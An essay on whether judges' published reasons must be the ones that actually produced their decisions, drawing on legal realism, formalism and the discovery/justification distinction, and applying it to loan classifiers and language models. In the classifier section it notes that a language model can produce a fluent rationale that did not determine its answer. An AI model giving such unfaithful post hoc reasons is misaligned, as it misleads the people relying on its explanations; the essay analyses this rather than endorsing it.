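# Do Judges' Published Reasons Have to Be Their Real Ones? The Judicial Debate as a Model for AI Decisions

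## How decisions are reached, how they are justified, and why the difference matters for algorithms

Courts usually publish reasons for their decisions, and for about a century lawyers and philosophers have argued over what those reasons have to be. On one view, a published reason should tell the reader what actually led the judge to the decision. On another, it only has to show that the decision is right in law, and how the judge privately reached it does not matter. The same disagreement has arisen again over computer programs that approve loans, screen job applicants or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, because people turned down by a program also want to know why.

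Suppose a prisoner asks a judge for parole, which is release on conditions before the sentence ends. His file shows that he assaulted another inmate eight months ago and has nowhere to live outside. The judge refuses. Her opinion cites both facts, correctly applies the legal test of danger to the public, and contains no false statement about him. But he was surly at the hearing, and she disliked him. She would have released a more likeable man with the same file and written an equally sound opinion citing the years he had served and the eight months without incident since the assault.

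The judge's defender can argue that the refusal was lawful and that she gave good grounds for it. Her critic will reply that she would have released a more charming man with the same file, although the law gives no weight to charm. This complaint depends on how she would have decided a hypothetical case, which no reader could discover from her opinion. It also depends on the law giving her some discretion. If a statute barred release for a year after any assault, her dislike of the man would not have changed the result.

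Suppose a bank uses a program to sort loan applications, and the program rejects one woman's application. In its letter, the bank cites her large debts and short credit history. Both facts are true, and any careful lender would weigh them. Yet the program would have accepted the same application from a different postcode. The program has no malice, and the bank's staff may not know that the postcode mattered, so perhaps no one has lied to her. Otherwise, her position is much like the prisoner's.

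### Rulings, opinions and the two schools

A *ruling* is what the court decides, such as a refusal of parole. An *opinion* is the text in which the court states its reasons, usually with a summary of the facts and an account of the law. When several judges hear a case together, a judge who agrees with the ruling but not the reasons may write a separate opinion. An *appeal* is a request that a higher court review the decision and, if necessary, change it. A *precedent* is an earlier decision that courts follow, or at least weigh, in later similar cases.

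Lawyers look in the written opinion for the rule a precedent sets. If an appeal court endorses what the parole judge wrote about recent assaults, her reasoning will help settle other prisoners' cases, but her dislike of one man will not.

Legal formalists and legal realists disagree about how far to trust judges' published opinions. *Legal formalism* is the view that judges can and should deduce their decisions from legal rules and the facts. Formalists take an opinion at face value, as a record of what the judge thought relevant, though some scholars doubt that anyone ever practised the doctrine in its pure form. *Legal realism*, which was strongest in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, is the view that legal rules alone do not explain how courts decide. Some realists held that judges settle on a result they think fair or useful and then reason backward to the law. Others thought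 that a judge's stated reasons are often, but not always, reliable.

### Discovery and justification

The terms used in this debate come from the philosophy of science. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology. He observed that actual thinking, even in scientists, is vague, wanders and skips steps. A philosopher assessing a piece of reasoning therefore works with a "rational reconstruction" of it, which fills in the missing steps. Reichenbach compared the difference between actual thinking and its reconstruction to the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to a public. He named the two sides the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*, and he rejected in advance the objection that nobody really thinks in the reconstructed way.

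The favourite example of the difference between reaching a conclusion and justifying it is a dream that Hempel recounts in *Scientific Inquiry*. The chemist August Kekulé had long failed to find a structure for the benzene molecule. Dozing by the fire, he saw atoms dancing in snakelike rows until one snake seized its own tail, and he woke with the idea of a ring. The dream gave nobody else a reason to believe in the ring. As evidence, Kekulé pointed to compounds that chemists could make. When they replaced one hydrogen atom in benzene, they only ever got a single product, as expected if all six carbon atoms occupy equivalent places. When they replaced two, they got three products, which the ring also explained. His former student Albert Ladenburg objected that Kekulé's ring, with its alternating single and double bonds, implied a further variety that no chemist had found, and Kekulé amended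 the theory in 1872.

Nothing in that exchange concerned the dream. Kekulé described it in a speech in 1890, 25 years after he published the theory, and some historians suspect that he made it up. If he did, that does not weaken the case for the benzene ring. Hempel concludes more generally that scientists may invent hypotheses however they like but should accept them only after critical scrutiny.

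The distinction is clearer if we treat the contexts as two questions about any claim: how did someone come to accept it, and is it justified? Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, quotes the philosophers Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer for this version. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other. Philosophers do not usually treat the distinction as a matter of before and after, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. A judge, for example, may well test arguments while she is still undecided.

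Reichenbach's own version of the distinction between discovery and justification was less clean, because he required a rational reconstruction to meet a "postulate of correspondence" with actual thinking. As Aufrecht reads him, the philosopher may tidy up a scientist's reasoning but must keep its logical errors, and only afterward, as a separate "critical task", judge whether the reasoning is any good. By that standard, an opinion made of considerations that never crossed the judge's mind would be a new argument for the same result, not a rational reconstruction of her thinking. Anyone who defends such an opinion by appealing to discovery and justification needs the two-question version rather than Reichenbach's.

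Reichenbach's emphasis on public justification carries over more easily. Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* describes discovery in Reichenbach's account as a process inside one person and justification as a communal one. Reichenbach often wrote of "control", which Richardson reads in the sense of the German *kontrollieren*, to check, as an engineer checks the wiring before believing a strange reading. Readers can check a judge's opinion in this way, but not the judge's mood. But the parallel with science has a weakness. Chemists could test the benzene ring against compounds that nobody had yet made, whereas a man who stays in prison gets no chance to show that he would have behaved well outside it.

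Legal theorists adopted the distinction anyway. *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) cites the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who separates what prompts a judge to favour one side from whether good reasons exist for favouring it. Richard Wasserstrom had already used the distinction to suggest that realists were studying discovery and formalists were studying justification. Silveira complains that writers on both sides use "discovery" and "justification" loosely, sometimes for a process and sometimes for the reasons involved in it. He says the reasons of discovery include the law, the consequences a judge hopes for, and her biases and prejudices. The reasons of justification may be the same ones that led her to the decision, or any other arguments she finds good enough to support it.

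### Operative reasons, justifying reasons and mere causes

Most of the difficulty lies in that last "or", partly because "reason" can mean either what favours an action or what moves someone to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives two cases. A finance minister may introduce a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce obesity in children. That fact both favours the tax and moves her to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. That fact moves her, but it does not count in favour of anything she ought to do in office. The benefit to children still favours the tax, whether or not she cares about it.

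A *justifying reason* is a consideration that supports a decision, whether or not it moved the decider. An *operative reason* is a consideration that moved the decider, so the decision depended on it. Decisions also have *mere causes*, such as a headache or a dislike that the judge never notices. These help explain the decision, but the judge did not take them into account, and they do not support the result.

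In the parole case, the assault fills every role. It supports refusal, because the law requires the judge to consider danger to the public. She also had it in mind when she decided, and it helped cause the result, because without it she would have released even a man she disliked. The lack of a home supports refusal too, but suppose she thought of it only after deciding, when she wanted a second ground for the opinion. Then it is only a justifying reason. If she presents it as something that led her to refuse, she has written a *post hoc rationalization*, a justification put together after the decision and presented as its source. The prisoner's surliness is a mere cause if she was unaware of its effect on her. If she had told herself that a few more months would teach him manners, it would have been a bad operative reason.

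So an opinion can be true and still leave something out, and the published reasons will often be only some of the real ones. If the judge had cited only the assault, she would have given a real reason for her decision but omitted a cause without which the prisoner would have gone free.

It is also not always easy to say which reasons a judge acted on. Asking what she would have done without a given fact is a good test of whether the decision depended on it, but the test fails when two grounds would each have been enough. Removing either one leaves the result unchanged, even though she relied on both. Nor does a list of the good reasons a person knew about show which of them the person acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone who sees two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour,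 but who acts on only one of them.

The parole judge's real reason can matter even if her ruling was right. Philosophers often discuss a rescuer who runs into a burning house to save a child, but only for praise and a reward. Most would say that he did the right thing but deserves little credit for it. One could likewise think less of the judge without objecting to her ruling. But the prisoner probably cares less about how much credit she deserves than about whether he would have gone home if he had smiled.

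### Classifiers, language models and two kinds of explanation

A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as borrowers who will probably repay and borrowers who probably will not. Usually no one writes its rule by hand. Developers collect the records of many earlier loans, with their outcomes, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers fit those outcomes as closely as the procedure can manage. In a very simple classifier the result might look like this:

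score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × debts) + (w₃ × years of credit history) + (w₄ × postcode value)

The bank refuses anyone whose score falls below a cut-off. A clerk who has the weights could work out how much each item raised or lowered the score. Larger classifiers may combine their inputs through millions of weights, and then nobody can work out each input's effect this way.

A *language model* is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, piece by piece, and then train further to give useful answers. Given the parole file, a current model will produce a decision and a competent opinion to go with it, both by the same process of continuing a text. A fluent opinion alone is therefore no evidence that the considerations in it determined the decision. Putting the reasons first does not prove that they did either, because a model can write an argument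 and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

An explanation of an output is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced that output, as the clerk's list of contributions to the score does. A *post hoc explanation* is built after the output. For example, an analyst might make many small changes to the loan application, note how the output shifts, and fit a short formula that imitates the large classifier for applicants like this one. The formula may describe the classifier well or poorly. An explanation can be both post hoc and faithful, because "post hoc" describes when it was made and "faithful" describes whether it is correct. The bank's letter might be neither faithful nor intended to be, if an employee simply chose two respectable grounds that fitted the file.

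A classifier has no motives and does not weigh considerations as a judge does, so its "operative reasons" can only be the inputs on which its output depended. But these are easier to test than a judge's reasons. The bank can run the same application again with a new postcode and see whether the output changes, while no one can repeat the parole hearing with a more pleasant prisoner and a judge who does not remember the first hearing.

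Philosophers of law disagree even about what to ask of a judge. In Silveira's account, Joseph Raz held that what matters is whether an action conforms to the reasons that apply to it, even if the person hit on it by chance. Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard cases one should ask whether the decision-maker acted responsibly, though on Silveira's reading he offered few tools for finding out. Legislators who write a right to an explanation into law must likewise choose whether people subject to a decision should be able to demand the reasons that produced it or reasons good enough to support it.

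## What judges say about deciding first and writing afterward

Judges' accounts of their own work are some of the best evidence for the realists' charge that judges reason backward from a result. But the charge combines three claims, and the accounts support some of them much better than others.

The *sequence claim* is that a judge reaches the result before working out the reasons. The *causal claim* is that the reasons in the opinion did not produce the result. The *concealment claim* is that the judge leaves out of the opinion whatever did produce it. One of these claims can be true when another is false, though people often treat them as the same. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and only then list the signs for a student. If she was responding to those signs, her list is still a correct account of why she said measles. In the parole case, the assault did help to produce the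 refusal, so the causal claim is false, but the judge still left out her dislike of the prisoner. A judge who wrote that sympathy had settled the matter, and then set out the law that allowed him to act on it, would conceal nothing, even though the legal reasons had not produced his decision.

### Hutcheson's hunch

The best-known account comes from Joseph Hutcheson, who had practised law for eighteen years and sat as a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) recalled that as a very young lawyer he heard a judge say he would brood over a difficult case and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson took this for a poor joke, but later he worked the same way himself. He decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In difficult ones he went through all the material he could find, brooded over it, and waited for "that intuitive flash of understanding".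 He added that he was describing the decision, not the "apologia" for it, by which he meant the opinion.

In one patent case, the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was an invention or only a mechanical improvement. Hutcheson told them he would read everything and then give his mind a chance to "hunch it out". The hunch came, and he ruled that the device was an invention and that the other side had infringed the patent. By his own account, he then wrapped the result in so much legal language that the lawyer who believed in logic accepted it as readily as the one who believed in hunches.

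That is good evidence for the sequence claim but much weaker evidence for the causal claim, because the hunch came after long study of the same materials that a judge cites in an opinion. Hutcheson's account of ship collisions shows how a hunch can be connected to those materials. Each crew swore to its own version, so he replayed the accident in his mind with every ship where its own witnesses had put it, looking for weak points. Eventually he had a hunch about a different arrangement, and he replayed the accident again to test it against the testimony. If he then wrote that the testimony fitted only one version of events, he was giving the reason that had convinced him.

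In *Intuition*, a chapter of *The Legal Mind*, Brożek discusses a 1928 case from Hutcheson's court. The Hornby Castle had signalled how it would pass a slow barge and then an oncoming vessel, the Cody, in the Houston ship channel. It swung too wide around the barge and, in danger of running aground, hit the Cody. Nobody disputed these facts. The Cody's lawyer blamed the Castle's pilot for departing from the signals. The Castle's lawyer replied that custom released a ship in danger from any agreement made by signal and obliged the other ship to keep clear. Hutcheson held that when rights conflict, the fault lies with whoever irresponsibly created the danger. He may have felt that the Castle was to blame before he could say why, but the principle could still express exactly what he had felt.

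Brożek stresses that the quality of a hunch depends on education and experience, and Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, likewise treats intuition as a skill. But a trained intuition can respond to things that the law ignores, and Hutcheson could not rule this out in his own case. He wrote that once he had decided, the way to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view". If so, he could not tell whether his opinion retraced it. He also remarked that some judges made the soundest decisions and wrote the dullest opinions, and that higher courts hardly ever upheld those decisions for the reasons the judges had given, which suggests that the written reasons were not what made the decisions sound.

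### Radin and Frank

Max Radin, a law professor, had published a similar account in 1925, which Hutcheson summarised with approval. Radin's judge hears the case, feels that it ought to go one way, and then looks for a legal category that supports that result. The hard part for him is stating acceptable reasons. But Radin also traced the judge's sense of a desirable result to his training, experience and general outlook. The law a judge has learned can therefore shape which result he prefers.

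Jerome Frank went further in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), arguing from psychology that people seldom reason from premises to a conclusion. They begin with a vague conclusion and look for premises to support it, and judges do the same. He said that no one would find this process described in judicial opinions. Frank was still a practising lawyer and did not become a judge until 1941, so he was citing other people's testimony more than giving his own.

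Frank's neatest illustration comes from a study by a Professor Tulin of how courts treated drunk drivers who had run someone over. In some states, including Iowa, courts held that such a driver was guilty of assault with intent to kill only if he had meant to kill. In others, such as Georgia, they treated recklessness as equivalent to intent. Although the courts seemed to disagree about what intent means, the two readings produced roughly the same punishment, because a judge in Iowa could give a stiff sentence for reckless driving alone, while a judge in Georgia could give only a mild one. Frank concluded that the judges had started from the punishment they wanted. If he was right, the example supports both the causal and the concealment claim, since readers of an opinion about intent would not learn that the desired punishment had decided the case. But Frank inferred this from a pattern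 of rulings, and he does not quote any of those judges as saying they reasoned this way.

Frank also made two concessions. He wrote that a judge who cannot find acceptable premises for his conclusion will give it up unless he is "arbitrary or mad". In a footnote, he warned against taking Hutcheson literally, because legal rules suggest hunches and help the judge check them. On this account, the result depends on the argument in one sense, because the judge would have dropped it if no argument had been available. But this does not mean the argument moved him, just as a man who would have cancelled his holiday if his passport had expired did not go on holiday because he had a passport.

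### What a judge can know about his own decision

The early accounts are less independent than they look. Hutcheson relied on Radin and quoted Benjamin Cardozo, and Frank relied on Hutcheson. Frank also quotes an older private letter by James Kent, who headed New York's court of equity a century earlier. Kent wrote that he first mastered the facts. Then he saw where justice lay, and "the moral sense decided the court half the time". Only after that did he search the authorities. Once in a while a technical rule got in his way, but he almost always found principles to suit his view. His account clearly supports the claim that the decision comes first, though he doesn't say how often he gave in to a rule that stood against it.

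A judge can report the order of events fairly reliably, because he can notice that he was sure of the result before he started writing. He can report deliberate omissions even more reliably, since he knows what he left out and has little to gain by admitting it. He has much more trouble reporting what made him sure, because he cannot hear the case afresh with a more likeable party or without the precedent to see whether he would still be sure. Psychologists have found that people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they chose as they did.

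Frank's own argument has this difficulty. He believed that a witness's cough or twang could sway a judge without the judge noticing. In a preface to the 1949 printing, written after he had joined the bench, he added red-haired women and fidgety men as examples, and warned that a trial judge's published explanation may misdescribe how he reached the decision. He hoped that judges would one day examine themselves and annotate their opinions with what they found. But if these influences are as well hidden as he thought, what judges say is poor evidence of whether they are present.

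Cardozo, then a judge of New York's highest court, was more cautious about how much he could see of his own reasoning. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, Cardozo (1921) wrote that it is far from easy for a judge to describe the process of deciding cases, even after following it a thousand times. He distinguished considerations near the surface of a judge's mind, which the judge will acknowledge once someone names them, from the likes, dislikes and habits "deep below consciousness". He had found no trace of favour or prejudice, in any sordid sense, among the judges he knew, but he doubted that any judge could entirely escape the outlook of the group he came from.

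Cardozo also discussed the strongest form of this claim, by the French jurist Raymond Saleilles, who had written that one wills the result at the beginning and finds the principle afterward. Cardozo thought this a useful corrective to the ideal of the perfectly objective judge, but too sweeping, because it ignores how narrowly the law confines the choice. He thought that most of the cases before his court could reasonably be decided only one way. In many others, the rule was certain and only its application to the facts was in doubt. The decisions in the remaining cases, a small but important group, would shape future law. When a case has only one reasonable answer, it matters little whether the judge sees the answer before the argument, since the same law probably accounts for both.

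### What judges admit to leaving out

Judges support the concealment claim most directly, because on this point they report what they or their colleagues did on purpose. Cardozo described how courts handled an old rule that a spoken agreement could not alter a contract bearing a seal. Judges who found the rule absurd gave it "lip service" while making many exceptions to it.

Richard Posner, who had sat on a federal appeals court for thirty years, wrote in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013) that judges tend not to be candid about how they decide. He explained that they like to say they merely apply the law because this deflects the losing side's anger and reassures legislators that the courts are not competing with them. Like Cardozo, though, he held that judges can decide most appeals satisfactorily by applying known law to the facts, so he did not think the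 claim was usually false. He said that formalist and realist judges handle such cases in the same way.

Posner's model formalist and model realist proceed differently when the usual legal materials support both sides. The formalist looks for a higher-level rule, such as one telling courts to defer to a government agency's reading of a statute, so that he doesn't have to rely on his own idea of a sensible result. The realist considers the purpose of the disputed rule and the consequences of each possible ruling. If a man is accused of reckless endangerment for firing a gun into the air, the realist wants to know how tall the nearby buildings were and how many people were in them and in the street.

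A judge of this sort can decide as the realists described without concealing it. He can put the buildings and the pedestrians into his opinion. Posner, who researched such background on the Web himself, wanted him to write so that a lay reader could follow. But Posner also said that in these difficult cases a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. If so, readers cannot tell from the quality of the published opinion why the judge chose one side over the other.

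Appeals court judges also leave things out of their opinions because they need other judges to agree. Patricia Wald (1995) drew on her years as a judge, and for a time chief judge, of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to report in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* that judges bargain a good deal over the grounds of a decision. If several rationales would support the result, an opinion's author uses the one that can win a majority, even when she prefers another. She may pass over a disputed issue with a stock phrase saying that the remaining arguments deserve no discussion. In a close case, a judge who was about to dissent may accept a result he dislikes if the opinion avoids a rationale he dislikes more.

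This is stronger support for the causal claim than anything in Hutcheson. The published rationale may not have persuaded any of the judges by itself, and each may have signed for a different reason. This can happen even if no judge had a hunch or a prejudice. Asking for the court's real reason wouldn't help the losing party, since there may not be just one.

### Opinions that "won't write"

Wald also gave evidence against the realists. She wrote that the true test of a result judges have agreed on comes when one of them has to reason it out on paper. It is "not so unusual" for that judge to change the intended rationale, or even the result, because "it just won't write". The legal scholar Thomas Baker wrote that everyone familiar with appeals has heard this expression. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) collects his remark and similar reports.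 The federal appeals judge Alvin Rubin wrote in 1981 that most judges had had the experience of studying the record, deciding to affirm or reverse, and then finding that they could not write an acceptable opinion reaching the result they wanted. Posner observed in 1995 that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on the page.

When a judge changes the result for this reason, the sequence claim is still true of her first view, because she reached it before she had an argument for it. But she held that view provisionally and gave it up for lack of a good argument, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that written reasons have no effect on the result. A judge who keeps the result and only replaces the rationale, however, is doing just what the realists described.

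None of these judges says how often writing changes the result. Wald's "not so unusual" covers changes of rationale as well as result. Rubin's "most" refers to judges, not cases, so it includes a judge who had the experience only once in a long career. Judges may also overestimate how often it happens, because they are more likely to remember an opinion they couldn't make work than the many that gave them no trouble. And writing tests a decision only when someone tries to write a full opinion. By Wald's figures, federal appeals courts used unpublished opinions for about 74 percent of the cases they decided on the merits in the year to September 1994, and they produced most of those opinions within hours or days. She thought that writing quickly to explain a settled result did not lead judges to reconsider it.

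These reports are also in tension with Posner's remark that a competent judge can write a respectable opinion for either side of a difficult case. If he is right, either result will "write" in such a case, and trying to write the opinion will not stop the judge from following her first inclination. Having to write should therefore constrain judges most when the law clearly excludes a result, and least in the evenly balanced cases where Hutcheson waited for his hunch.

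## The argument that a ruling can be justified however it was reached

Richard Wasserstrom, an American philosopher who taught law, thought the realists were probably right about hunches but wrong about what followed from them. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), he imagined a scientist who announces a cancer vaccine that he found by writing 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. This is a ridiculous way to do research, but the vaccine should be judged by whether it protects people, and trials can show that however the scientist picked it. Wasserstrom compared a judge's hunch to the slip of paper. It suggests a ruling, and the judge must then find out whether the ruling is justified.

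His reply to the realists has four steps:

1. How a judge came to a decision and whether the decision is justified are separate questions.
2. The realists' evidence, such as Hutcheson's account of his hunches, concerns how judges come to their decisions.
3. Formalism, in the version worth defending, concerns how judges can justify their decisions: by deriving them from legal rules and giving good reasons for choosing those rules.
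4. Therefore the realists' evidence does not refute formalism in that version.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, where Wasserstrom gave up the older formalist claim that opinions record how judges think. He also simplified the realists' position, as Anderson argues in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making* (1992). Frank, a realist, described a judge who broods, has a hunch, checks it against the rules, decides, and then writes the opinion. Wasserstrom credited the realists with the hunch and the formalists with the checking, although Frank had described both.

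This conclusion leaves open how many rulings are justified. Wasserstrom could accept that judges often reach a result before they have reasons for it, and even that the reasons did not produce it. He could also answer the charge of concealment, because he read an opinion as a report of how the judge tested the decision, and leaving out the hunch deceives nobody who reads it that way. But such a report is false if the judge never did the testing. Wasserstrom also held that people should not act on a conclusion until they have tested it, so his argument does not justify a ruling when the judge looks for arguments only after issuing it.

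### Justifying the decision and then the rule

Wasserstrom wanted judges to justify a decision at two levels, by showing that it follows logically from a legal rule and that the rule itself is desirable. He took this structure from a debate within utilitarianism, the theory that right conduct is whatever produces the most happiness. An "extreme" utilitarian considers the effects of each act, while a "restricted" utilitarian considers the effects of a general rule and then follows the rule.

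In one of his examples, a man leaves his gun with a friend, who promises to return it on request. After talking several times about suicide, the man turns up in despair and asks for the gun. An extreme utilitarian can refuse because of what would probably happen next. A restricted utilitarian seems bound to hand it over, since "always keep your promises" is a useful rule. Wasserstrom replied that a careful restricted utilitarian would find a better rule, which makes an exception when keeping a promise would very probably cause an immediate death.

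Judges who followed this procedure could not have claimed to accept the old rule about sealed contracts while quietly making exceptions to it. They would have had to argue that it was a bad rule. But the gun example also shows how much freedom the second level gives a judge, who can escape an unwelcome result by writing an exception into the rule. Her freedom is limited because she must be willing to defend the exception in every later case it covers, including cases in which it helps someone she dislikes.

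The logical step settles only part of a dispute. Silveira discusses a Canadian case in which a moving car hit a parked car, which then hit a woman who was opening the boot of her own car. An arbiter had to decide which of two insurers should pay her benefits. Company B had to pay if she had been an "occupant" of her car, and company A had to pay if she had not. Either conclusion follows logically once the arbiter has decided what "occupant" means, but he cannot determine the meaning by logic.

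The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick dealt with this difficulty in *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978). He called deducing a decision from a rule and the facts *first-order justification*. When rival readings of the law lead to opposite decisions, the judge also needs *second-order justification*, which tests the readings against each other. A reading must make sense in the legal system, by being consistent with binding rules and fitting the law's general principles. It must also make sense in the world, so the judge imagines courts applying it in all similar cases and asks whether the consequences would be acceptable in terms of justice, common sense, public benefit and convenience.

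In the insurance case, an agreement between insurers used the word "pedestrian", so reading "occupant" to make the woman both a pedestrian and an occupant would not make sense in the system. Reading it to cover anyone touching a car would not make much sense in the world, because it would include a stranger leaning on the bonnet.

### The comparison with science

MacCormick modelled his second-order tests on Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers deduce predictions from rival theories and compare the predictions with experimental results. The comparison appeals to defenders of judicial reasoning because scientists can judge an idea objectively even if its origin is very odd.

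In *Discovery and Justification in Science and Law* (1984), the legal philosopher Martin Golding considered the argument that judges cannot be objective if subjective factors are essential to explaining their decisions. He suspected that more people accepted the realist account of judging than openly admitted it. He also noticed a similar complaint in the philosophy of science. Norwood Russell Hanson thought his colleagues focused too much on the logic of the finished research report, much as Frank thought legal theorists focused too much on judges' opinions.

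Kekulé's benzene ring and Hutcheson's patent ruling both had subjective origins. Chemists' tests made the ring objective despite its origin, and legal tests could do the same for a ruling if they are good enough.

Anderson gives several reasons to think they are weaker. Scientists can use a single set of experimental results to decide between two theories, because both make predictions about the same events. A judge choosing between two rulings has to assess the consequences of each, and one may be more just while the other benefits the public more. She can't settle by experiment which should count for more. She often has to imagine the consequences, too. A court that is asked to let people sue for purely financial losses may fear a flood of lawsuits, but it has to decide before it can find out whether they will come. Another judge also can't repeat the weighing the way another chemist can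 repeat an experiment, because he will bring his own values to it.

### When the law supports both sides

Posner's remark that a judge could write a respectable opinion for either side of a difficult case is therefore a serious problem for Wasserstrom. If Posner is right, a good opinion shows that the law permitted the result, but not that it ruled out the opposite one. The parole judge could have written a sound opinion either way, so the law did not determine her choice. Wasserstrom would treat whatever did determine it as part of the process of discovery and set it aside.

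The legal philosopher Brian Leiter has reconstructed the realists' argument that the law is often *indeterminate* in this way. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter, 2010) defines formalists as those who hold that the legitimate legal reasons available to a judge justify only one outcome, in every case or in a significant range of contested cases. The realists replied that lawyers have conflicting but equally legitimate ways of reading the same statute or precedent.

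In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, Cardozo's court had to decide whether a car manufacturer was liable for an owner's injury caused by a defective wheel. Earlier cases had imposed liability for "imminently dangerous" things such as loaded guns and poison. The court reasoned that a car, too, is reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly, and it held the manufacturer liable. It could have read the precedents more narrowly and confined them to things like guns and poison, which are dangerous even when nobody has made a mistake.

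The usual answer is that the legal questions raised in appeals are harder than most. A driver who has plainly parked illegally pays the fine. People seldom pay lawyers to appeal when the law is clearly against them, so doubtful questions are much more common in appeal courts than in ordinary life. According to Leiter (2009), most realists claimed only that legal reasoning is indeterminate in most cases that reach appellate review.

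The philosopher Leslie Green asked why the law is not indeterminate everywhere if lawyers have conflicting ways of reading every statute. Leiter (2024), in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis*, replies that a "legitimate" way of reading is one that lawyers and judges actually accept. How often the accepted ways conflict is then a matter of fact, and he says the realists gathered extensive evidence that the conflict is most apparent on appeal. On this view, the clarity of everyday law depends on agreement among lawyers, so a rule that seems obvious now could become unclear if they started to disagree about it.

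The outcomes of appeals may be less doubtful than this answer suggests. Cardozo wrote in 1924 that legal rules "predestined" the outcome of 90 percent of cases, and by 1960 the realist Karl Llewellyn agreed that a considerable share of American appeals were "foredoomed". *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* (2022) cites both and points out that this certainty still needs explaining. The rules may explain it, as Cardozo thought. But rulings might also be predictable because the judges share a background and an outlook, in which case their predictability would not be evidence that the law constrained the judges.

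A legal question may have a right answer even when there are good arguments on both sides. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, argues that the realists showed only that lawyers with normal abilities, training and resources cannot discover the answers to many legal questions. This preserves more of the traditional view of law than most scholars think possible. But the losing party still cannot tell from the opinion whether the judge found the right answer or picked a side.

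Defenders of published reasons can reasonably say that the indeterminacy objection applies to a minority of cases. In those cases they can still turn to Wasserstrom's second level, where the judge admits that the law allows both results and defends one by its consequences. The loser then has an argument to dispute, but cannot tell from it whether the same argument would have won if he had been on the other side.

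### Testing a decision also takes insight

In Wasserstrom's example, a scientist makes a wild guess and then tests it carefully. Anderson thinks this contrast between guessing and testing misdescribes legal thinking, because testing a solution takes as much insight as finding one. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, who studied how people solve problems in many fields.

One of Anderson's examples is a doctor whose patient has stomach aches, vomits and has an enlarged stomach. It occurs to her that he has a stomach ulcer. To test the idea, she must think of other conditions that could produce the same symptoms. If a duodenal ulcer could, she needs more evidence and must think of a way to get it, such as an ultrasound scan. No rule determines when she should stop. For Lonergan, a judgment is sound when there are no further relevant questions, but a careless person may stop thinking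 of questions while many relevant ones remain.

A judge in a murder trial is in much the same position. The law requires that the accused intended to cause death or grievous bodily harm, but the judge has to work out which facts would be enough to show this in this case. Legal tests also shape the search for an answer, because a judge looks from the start for a ruling that will fit the precedents. A precedent may also suggest a ruling, as guns and poison suggested an answer about cars. Zenon Bankowski, another critic of Wasserstrom, concluded that testing is part of discovery. We would not normally say that a scientist had discovered a cure for cancer until she had shown that it worked.

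These examples count heavily against any theory that divides judging into an irrational stage followed by a logical one, but Wasserstrom's argument does not depend on these stages. He accepted that standards of justification guide the search for an answer, and that the same person usually does both the searching and the testing. His first step requires only that how someone reached an answer and whether the answer is justified be different questions. The doctor may think of the scan suddenly, but a colleague can check whether the result shows an ulcer.

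The objection is more serious for MacCormick, who hoped that justification would keep arbitrary influences on judges under control. If a judge needs insight to see which questions are relevant, whatever distorted her hunch may also distort how she tests it. The parole judge who dislikes a prisoner may never think to ask what his eight months without incident show about him. She would then sincerely believe that her decision had passed the test.

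### The bribed judge

Some rulings seem wrong because of how the judge reached them, even if nobody can fault the opinion. In 1939 a jury convicted Martin Manton, the former senior judge of the federal appeals court in Manhattan, of "selling justice" to rich litigants and others for at least $235,600. TIME reported that more than 3,000 cases from his 21 years on the court might be reopened. Someone who had lost one of those cases could ask for a new hearing without first finding a mistake in Manton's opinion.

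If a bribed judge writes a flawless opinion, Wasserstrom's first step seems to imply that the ruling is justified and that the bribe is just a fact about discovery, like the scientist's hat. Most people would find this hard to accept. The draw from the hat did not favour any of the slips, whereas the bribe was meant to favour one side.

The best reply is to distinguish a justified ruling from a legitimate one. Silveira gives the example of a country that requires its courts to sit in public. A public trial does not show that the verdict is correct, but it is part of what makes the verdict legitimate. An impartial judge can be a requirement of the same kind. The bribed judge's ruling may then be what the law requires, even though he should not have been the one to make it. The remedy is for an honest judge to hear the case again, and she may well reach the same result.

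This reply works when the law allows only one result, since the bribe then made no difference to who won. When the law allows either result, the bribe may have decided the case, and the loser has been cheated of a real chance of winning. The reply also creates a problem for anyone who thinks that only the published reasons matter. If a losing party is entitled to a judge uninfluenced by money, he has a complaint about how the judge reached the ruling, whether or not the ruling is justified. The prisoner whom the parole judge disliked could make a similar complaint, even though nobody bribed the judge.

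### Which parts of a ruling can be separated

Much of the dispute over whether discovery and justification can be separated comes from treating each as a single thing. Silveira divides both into reasons, acts and processes. Applied to the arbiter in the insurance case, his scheme looks like this:

| | Discovery | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Whatever moved the arbiter towards his answer, including any bias | The arguments he offers to the insurers |
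| Acts | The flashes of insight, such as seeing that "pedestrian" might help to define "occupant" | Stating the arguments, in speech or writing |
| Processes | Ordering and testing his ideas until he reaches an answer | Finding arguments that other people should accept, and putting them into words |

The arbiter could have an idea about the word "pedestrian" without writing a paragraph about it, so the two acts are easy to separate.

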